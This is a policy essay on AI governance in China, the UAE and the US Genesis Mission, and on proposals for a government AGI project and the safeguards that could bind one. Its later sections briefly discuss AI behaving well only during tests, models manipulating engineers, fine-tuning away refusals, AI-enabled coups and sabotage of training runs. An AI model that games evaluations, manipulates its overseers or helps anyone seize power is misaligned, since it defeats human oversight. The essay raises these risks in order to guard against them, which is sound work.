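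FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* attributes the military claim about DeepSeek to an official who spoke to Reuters in 2025. The claim is plausible, since DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and any army can download them. But an army's use of a free model is not evidence that the developer is helping it, and the official worked for a rival government.

The US government has since ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, under the same 2018 law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order describes DeepSeek as privately owned and warns that Chinese law gives the state extensive access to companies' systems. The risk of such access is a good reason to keep American officials' data off DeepSeek's servers, but it doesn't show that the company works for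 the Chinese military.

Yitu's and Huawei's sales to the state are much better documented, because Cheng and Lim found the contracts on the government's procurement website. Similarly, iFlytek's filings show that China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, holds shares in iFlytek and has a seat on its board.

### Is China lenient to its champions?

The campaign against the platforms is strong evidence that China has no general policy of leniency. The state fined Alibaba $2.8 billion even though the company had been on the list of champions since 2017. Officials also accepted large losses in other industries and nearly destroyed private tutoring.

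Ordinary content rules are also demanding. Specialist teams from the CAC test how a chatbot answers politically sensitive questions before approving it. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The increase could mean that the CAC became more relaxed, or that more companies learned how to pass the tests.

China has regulated dangerous capabilities much more lightly than political content. In July 2024 Communist Party leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. The security assessment in the 2023 measures applies to services that could sway public opinion. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might pass it easily if it does not criticise the Party.

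In terms of Konisky and Teodoro's model, the CAC would face serious consequences for tolerating a chatbot that criticises Xi, but might face none for a weak test of hacking skills until an accident happened. The CAC's strictness about content is therefore poor evidence that it would be strict about safety. The state wants the content rules for its own reasons and gives up little by enforcing them. It gave up more by fining Alibaba, but officials imposed that fine when the economy was booming.

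Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan look more like favouritism, but they don't show that its status as a champion mattered, because Wuhan might have welcomed any company with a working driverless car. The softer rules of July 2023 also helped Baidu's smaller competitors. Outsiders could properly compare the treatment of champions and other developers only if the CAC published how long each company waited for approval and how often it was refused. On the present evidence, China favours some subjects of regulation over others more clearly than it favours particular companies. The state's own systems get the lightest treatment, since the 2023 measures appear not to apply to them.

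### Sheikh Tahnoon's offices in the UAE

The UAE government funds the development of AI models as well as buying them. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models and released Falcon 40B openly in 2023. The state-backed Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence worked with G42 on Jais, a model for Arabic and English. In 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open model from Alibaba. These models are well behind the best American and Chinese ones, so the UAE matters more to frontier AI for its money and data centres than for its models.

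Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, holds posts on almost every side of this business:

| Post | What it covers | Latest report of him in it |
|---|---|---|
| National security adviser, since 2016 | Security policy | November 2026 |
| Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, since 2023 | Government of the richest emirate | November 2026 |
| Chairman of Abu Dhabi's AI council | AI policy, research and investment | October 2026 |
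| Chairman of G42 | AI services and data centres | July 2026 |
| Chairman of MGX | State-backed investment in AI | July 2026 |

Al-Ittihad's *طحنون بن زايد يلتقي مستشار الأمن القومي البريطاني* (2026) gives Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed's government posts, and Outlook India's profile *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* gives his company posts. Abu Dhabi's AI council is the emirate's "supreme authority" for AI projects, according to *In presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. The council's members include Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive.

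If the council considered restricting a G42 model, its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, would be deciding whether to hurt a company he also chairs. As security adviser, he might also want to use the model. The US Atomic Energy Commission had similar conflicts, but it was run by five commissioners and overseen by a committee of Congress. Defenders of the UAE's arrangement could say that it avoids the deadlock at the American weapons plants, where the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't sue the Energy Department. Sheikh Tahnoon could presumably stop a dangerous G42 project quickly if he wanted to.

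The federal government has its own AI council, under Sheikh Mansour, another of the president's brothers. In October 2026 it reviewed a plan to connect ministries to a national system of AI agents (WAM, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI*, 2026). The UAE is spending about $3.5 billion by 2027 on innovation and on AI for government departments (The National, *Sheikh Tahnoon meets Tony Blair to discuss AI and government efficiency*, 2026). Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI in November to use its technology in public services and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, is an investor in OpenAI.

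### Conditions on American chips

The strongest limit on G42 comes from American suppliers and officials, who have changed how the company behaves. No Emirati regulator is known to have done so. G42 needs American chips, and US officials feared that it would pass the technology to China. Outlook India, citing an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that a CIA operative first spied on G42 and later advised Sheikh Tahnoon on how the company could win the US government's trust. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei's equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under security assurances to the US and Emirati governments.

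The US government relaxed its export controls on the UAE in July 2026. It still requires a licence to send advanced chips there, but exempts Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight large American companies. G42 and its cloud business, Core42, are exempt for 270 days, until April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export experts had never seen such a clause and didn't know whether G42 would have to move its legal home or sell a majority of its shares.

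This threat gives G42 a strong reason to obey American rules, but those rules are meant to protect American technology and interests. Officials considering a new approval look at US national security, foreign policy and the company's record of compliance. G42 could meet every condition and still sell the Emirati police a surveillance system that would be illegal in Europe.

The US government can also relax the conditions for reasons unrelated to G42's behaviour. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the July change followed Emirati air strikes on Iran, and that in January 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company belonging to the Trump family. Under the new rule, the US government also promises to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, which had used the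 Trump family company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)).

The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the UAE's help in a war is enough of an explanation on its own. But Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return. The regulator here is a foreign government with business and military interests in the company it regulates.

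The US government's threat to withhold chips will also weaken as G42 receives them. If G42 has a fifth of the chips it wants, losing the rest would be a severe penalty. Once it has them all, the government can threaten to withhold only repairs, software and the next generation of chips. Becoming an American company would put G42 under US law more permanently, but the UAE would lose some control over its national champion.

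### Who can refuse, and what foreigners can check

| | China | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | The CAC can suspend a public service, but it answers to the Party's leaders | The chairman of Abu Dhabi's AI council also chairs G42 |
| Legislature | The National People's Congress almost always supports the leadership | The Federal National Council can only advise |
| Developers | Founders run most companies but can't safely defy the Party | The ruling family controls the main company |
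| Foreign suppliers | The US restricts chips, but Chinese companies have stockpiles and domestic alternatives | The US can withdraw G42's exemption |

Courts in both countries are also far less independent of their leaders than the US courts where Anthropic sued the Pentagon. China has more internal disagreement than the UAE, since its ministries and cities compete and its scholars got the 2023 draft changed. But these disagreements were about rules for companies, and nobody outside the leadership could have forced the army or the police to accept a limit.

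American chip controls have less influence over AI safety in China than in the UAE, partly because China makes some of its own chips. The Emirati company G42 could get more chips by changing its behaviour. But the US restricts sales to China mostly to slow a rival, so the Chinese company DeepSeek can't expect to gain unrestricted access by testing its models more carefully.

Foreign governments can still check a lot about AI in China and the UAE. Anyone can download DeepSeek's main models, and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, did so in 2026. It ran nine sets of tests on DeepSeek V4. Two were not public, so the company couldn't have trained the model to pass those two. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, while DeepSeek had suggested two or three, according to Tech Times. Governments can test the UAE's Falcon and K2 Think in the same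 way. Procurement contracts and company accounts also reveal some state purchases and shareholdings.

Other governments would have difficulty finding out what a ministry had done to its own copy of a model. *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Each side can choose what to disclose, however. American inspectors could probably learn more in the UAE, where the chips come with conditions. They could count the chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre, but without the operator's records they couldn't tell whether the chips were running a tax office's chatbot or a surveillance system.

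## The Genesis Mission and proposals for a government AGI project

The US government buys most of its AI, but since November 2025 it has also had a large programme of its own, the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs. The department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories and still regulates most of its own nuclear safety. It also does most of the checking of Genesis. Some people want the government to go much further and develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work.

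### Money, companies and computers

President Trump created the Genesis Mission with an executive order in which he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. According to the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Energy Secretary runs the programme and the president's science adviser gives it general direction. The Energy Department must build a platform where scientists can train models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments.

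The Department of Energy announced $320 million for the first Genesis Mission projects in December 2025, largely at national laboratories, as Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). By October 2026 there were 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work.

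Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among the first 24 organisations to sign cooperation agreements, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). A later department list of partners includes Google, OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic. The department gives no reason on the list, but in February 2026 Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In May, Reflection AI, which develops open models, became a supplier to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

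The programme's computers are at different stages:

| Computer | Laboratory | Size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AI chips | Open to scientists, with half its time for Genesis |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Not stated | Due in 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Not stated | Due in 2028 |
| National supercomputing centre | Argonne | 100,000 AI chips | Planned; its first phase needs at least $6 billion of private money |

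The Lux figures come from TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). The Los Alamos dates come from Bennet's *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026). Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026) describes the Argonne plan.

### How far Genesis is from training a frontier model

Lux could train a fairly large model. Its peak speed is 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in a low-precision arithmetic suited to AI. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would need 29 days for 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which companies had to report to the government under President Biden's revoked order, would take about 145 days, or nearly ten months if Genesis used only its half of the machine.

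But a frontier developer also needs data, experienced staff, and computing power for experiments and failed runs. Genesis shares Lux among many projects, such as designing fusion plants and forecasting river levels. Genesis's leaders also aren't trying to compete with the companies, and a slide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) summarises the plan as "DOE starts where industry stops".

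Genesis-Science-1, which the department announced in August 2026, is the programme's closest thing to a general-purpose model. It is an open-weight model that anyone will be able to download. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) explains that Arcee, a private developer, will find the computing power and train the model. The national laboratories will supply scientific material, design tests and judge the results. The model is meant for work such as modernising old scientific software and running long simulations.

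A laboratory that holds a model's weights can run it without depending on a supplier and keep the same version for years, which helps researchers who need to repeat an old result. Genesis-Science-1 is a state-backed model, but a private company does most of the building.

### AI for nuclear weapons work

Seven of the 26 challenges the department first set for Genesis concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026). Some are defensive, such as tracing the origin of radioactive material after an attack. Others involve searching the records of old weapons tests or helping new designs reach production faster. The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin told the magazine that nobody is proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons. He worries more that people will treat AI as an oracle when judging whether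 an attack is under way.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear warheads, asked companies for ideas on classified AI a week after Trump's order. The agency listed faster weapons development among its aims and was interested in "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering" (NNSA, 2025). This could mean models that correct their predictions after each experiment, which would be ordinary science, or models that help design their successors, which would be much harder to control. The NNSA's weapons office has since given Amazon Web Services a $10 million pilot project to test AI in a classified cloud, FedScoop reported.

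According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the department also plans to tune American companies' frontier models for its own work and the NNSA's. The developers' public tests may not reliably show how the tuned versions behave, as with the Pentagon's modified models.

### Who sets and checks the safety rules

Trump's order requires the platform to meet federal rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply chains. These rules do more to prevent theft and spying than to prevent harm caused by Genesis itself. The order doesn't assign any outside body to check the models. The Energy Secretary must report to the president every year on progress, users and partnerships, but need not report accidents or failed safety tests. Nobody can go to court to enforce the order.

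The programme's own staff therefore do most of the checking. The team that builds and adapts the models also writes tests of their accuracy and safety. Another laboratory team wrote the guidance on monitoring AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026), the programme's director, Darío Gil, described exercises in which one team uses AI to attack the system and another defends it. These practices are sensible, but everyone involved works for the programme or one of its partners, and the department wants results quickly.

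The arrangements for Genesis-Science-1 are somewhat better, because the scientists who judge its work are separate from the company that trains it. People will have to approve its decisions on safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and outsiders can test the model once they can download it. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* leaves further controls to whichever institution runs the model, so a careless laboratory could run the same weights under weaker controls than a careful one.

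Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group based near the Livermore laboratory, fears that staff will use AI to speed up safety reviews at nuclear facilities. A model that missed a hazard or relied on an old record could leave workers without the right protection. The group gives no example of this happening, and it opposes the laboratory's weapons work in general. Still, the fear is reasonable, because the plans for Genesis include using AI to help plan safety at hazardous sites. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could ask how a weapons plant uses such tools, but it could not order changes.

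Government self-regulation is less of a concern for a model that predicts river levels than for one trained on bomb designs. Biology models fall in between. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law & AI told Scientific American that faster research could also produce instructions for biological weapons. The institute sees Genesis as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Outside testing could start with the biology models and the NNSA's, since most of the 297 projects probably don't need it.

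### Three proposals to go further

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and predicted that the US would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies and that no government would leave so powerful a weapon to a private company. He expected the companies to join the project more or less willingly, much as defence contractors work with the Pentagon.

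The deadline hasn't passed. By December 2026 the government had become much more involved in frontier AI, as he expected, but had not brought the companies' research together.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies, and the Pentagon to give the industry priority for scarce supplies. The government also compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but the programme's official goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

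Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for public ownership on different grounds. They propose that if investors decide the companies can't make a profit, the government should turn the research side into something like the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies should run the data centres as public utilities. The models could then be open and serve the public instead of advertisers and shareholders.

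The condition looks unlikely to be met for now, given how highly investors valued Anthropic when it went public in November. Schneier and Sanders also reject AGI as a goal, so their plan would not satisfy the Commission. They count on Congress to provide better oversight than investors give the companies. But the national laboratories are a discouraging model for this, because the Energy Department owns most of them and has resisted outside safety regulation for decades.

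### The risk of sabotage and other objections

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke America's rivals. If China thought the US was about to control AI far beyond human ability, it might sabotage the project rather than accept permanent inferiority. It could corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to deter any state from a bid for dominance, much as nuclear weapons deter attack. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

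Barnett and Scher point out that this deterrence is stable only if each country can see the other's project and damage it. A government project would try to prevent both. Those efforts might make sabotage impossible, or tempt a rival to strike before the defences were complete. A company with a large lead could provoke a rival too, but a government project would look more like preparation for war.

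Barnett and Scher raise a more basic objection, that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people. They rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting dictatorship, and low-risk only for misuse by terrorists and criminals. These ratings are their own judgements, and they consider most futures with advanced AI unacceptably dangerous. A supporter could answer that private companies face the same technical problem and can't stop to solve it, because their competitors would overtake them.

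*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no side on whether the US should have such a project, but argues that a single project could set one rule for when to pause, without fear that a less careful American company would carry on. However, this would address only domestic competition. If the government started the project to beat China, officials would have the same reason to continue after a failed test as a company has now.

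### One national project, several companies or an alliance

A third possibility is a project that the US shares with its allies and with companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes to begin with a pilot, expand it if it works and eventually bring in the remaining private projects. The main differences are probably these:

| | One US project | Several companies | A US-led allied project |
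|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Military-grade protection, but one spy could steal everything | Weaker protection, and several targets | Strong protection, but more countries that could leak |
| Racing | No race at home, perhaps a fiercer one with China | Companies race each other as well as China | No race among partners, but China stays outside |
| Concentration of power | Very high, under one president | Spread among a few companies | Spread among governments, if each has a real veto |
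| Outside scrutiny | Mostly people whom the government has cleared | Courts, customers, regulators and independent testers | Partner governments, but perhaps not the public |

States have a security advantage over AI companies. In 2024 no AI company had security that was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. But governments can help companies with security without taking over their research, so this argument alone doesn't justify a national project.

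An allied project would give foreign officials a reason and perhaps a right to object to a dangerous decision. But the senior partner can end the arrangement. After British scientists helped the United States develop the atomic bomb, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958. Partners would have more protection if they held part of the computing power on their own territory.

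Having several companies develop frontier AI under a public regulator seems best for enforcing safety rules, because the government would not be enforcing them against itself. Outsiders could also compare how the government treated each company. The advantage shrinks as the government comes to depend on the companies or buys shares in them, and it would disappear if the government took over their research.

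### Safeguards that could bind a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a safety board, auditors and protected channels for dissent. Work on AI-enabled coups also proposes limits on who may give the models orders. The table also includes Congress, which would have to create the board.

| Safeguard | What it can compel | What secrecy does to it | How a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
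| A safety board created by law | A halt, if nobody may proceed without its approval | Only people with clearances can check its reasoning | Dismiss members or appoint compliant ones |
| Oversight by Congress | Testimony and reports, and a halt if it refuses the money | Few members learn the details | Find other money, or rely on a loyal majority |
| Cleared outside auditors | Access to records and models | The public can't read their findings | Withdraw their clearances |
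| Protected whistleblowers | A review, and perhaps a short pause | They can't lawfully take secrets to the press | Punish them indirectly, for example through their clearances |
| Limits on who may instruct the models | Several people's agreement to a dangerous order | Misuse stays hidden unless outsiders see the logs | Retrain the model or switch off the controls |

#### A safety board

The board would consist of civilian experts with full access to the project. Staff would have to convince it that the model was safe before training began, after the main training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to new systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. The weapons plants' Safety Board is a partial precedent for the membership, but the new board's decisions would be binding.

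If approval requires two-thirds of a five-member board, the project needs four votes, but it needs only two if two seats are empty and the law counts only serving members. If the law always required four votes, a board with three members left could approve nothing until the president filled a seat. The president could still choose someone who would approve everything, so Congress would also have to restrict appointments and rule out dismissals without cause, like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025.

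An honest board would probably have to stop the project often. Regulators require a nuclear reactor's designers to show that a major meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case of that kind for AI much more advanced than today's. So the government would come under pressure to overrule the board quite early, and perhaps repeatedly.

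#### Congress and the auditors

Congress's strongest power is over money, as its rejection of the $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department shows. But Genesis also gets computing time from companies, and Argonne hopes to pay for its new centre mostly with private investment. An AGI project with the same kind of support could survive a budget cut. Wilson and Rachal saw this problem in the Tennessee Valley Authority, which had its own income. To address it, Congress could forbid the project to use any computing power, including gifts, that Congress hadn't approved.

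Auditors could report on the project to both Congress and the board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who tracked American spending in Afghanistan, with staff who understand AI. A separate team would estimate the risk of disaster at each step, so that the people who want to proceed don't also decide how dangerous it is. She would recruit experts from independent testing groups such as METR, though their clearances would still come from the government they were checking.

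The auditors would need to examine how the model was trained as well as the finished model, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The timing of tests matters too. In 2025 OpenAI's policy was to run new tests whenever effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms, had doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold one. If a project's effective compute grew 64-fold, these rules would lead to six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

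#### Whistleblowers and emergency pauses

The project's engineers would probably notice a danger first. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any of them could have a designated colleague stop a training run. That colleague would avoid talking to the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the pause within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from higher up. A spy could abuse this power to delay the project, but only briefly, which would do little harm compared with an irreversible accident.

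Less urgent disagreements could go to a panel outside the engineer's chain of command, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a representative could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Federal law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public. An engineer might struggle to prove such a danger when experts still dispute the risk, so one proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

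Even then, officials could remove the engineer from the job by revoking their security clearance. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review the reasons for denying a clearance. A law on the AGI project would have to let somebody outside the project review those reasons.

#### Limits on who may instruct the models

Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, which makes a coup hard to organise. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle. A leader who controlled enough capable AI systems would need fewer people to cooperate, and somebody could secretly train the systems to be loyal to one person.

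The project could train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power, and require two officials from different institutions to approve any dangerous task. It could also send a record of every instruction to auditors who answer to Congress. These safeguards would work even against the project's own leaders, unlike a rule they promise to follow. But fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so the same two officials should also have to approve any retraining. Otherwise, one person could remove a refusal and then give the order the model would have refused.

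### Convincing a rival state

A government may want a foreign rival to limit its AI as well. But if the government exempts its own project from its laws and keeps the work secret, the rival has little reason to believe that the government will slow down too.

Suppose the rival would gain 4 if both countries slowed down, and lose 8 if it slowed down while the US secretly carried on. Let $p$ be its estimate of the chance that the US keeps its word. Slowing down makes sense for the rival only if

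$$4p > 8(1-p),$$

so $p$ must be more than two-thirds. Few governments would trust a secret foreign project that much. Now suppose inspectors would discover cheating three times out of four, early enough to cut the rival's loss to 2. The average loss from being cheated falls to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5, and $p$ needs to be only 47 per cent. The rival can then agree even if it thinks the US is slightly more likely to cheat than not.

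The limits on the nuclear arsenals of America's main rivals came from agreements that also bound the US. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) didn't limit those arsenals. It let the US and four other countries keep their bombs while most of the world accepted inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar bargain in which only countries with certified AI rules could import advanced chips. China, which makes some of its own chips, would probably demand that American projects accept the same rules.

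Computing power is the easiest to check. By one estimate, a frontier training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, and would be hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips in a known data centre and look for tampering. They could also send coded queries to randomly chosen chips, without needing to see the secret work. A late response might mean that a chip was being used for an undeclared training run.

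Other promises are much harder to verify. Foreign inspectors couldn't easily tell what a model was for, who gave it orders or whether officials had pressured the safety board. Fine-tuning takes little computing power, so a government could turn a permitted model into a military one almost unnoticed. Better algorithms also let developers do more with each chip, so a limit on computing power would need regular revision.

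Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a national laboratory should start developing these methods now, outside the secret project, so that foreign experts can take part. Sandia National Laboratories already works on verification and remote sensing. Both sides would find it easier to trust a method they had helped to build.

A government that doesn't let its own regulators inspect a programme might still accept foreign inspectors if it got something in return. In 1988, the year Congress created the weapons plants' advisory Safety Board, Soviet inspectors began permanent monitoring at a missile plant in Utah under a new arms treaty. The United States accepted this because American inspectors could do the same at a plant in Russia. A similar exchange for AI would probably have to start with data centres, since neither side is likely to let the other examine its best models.
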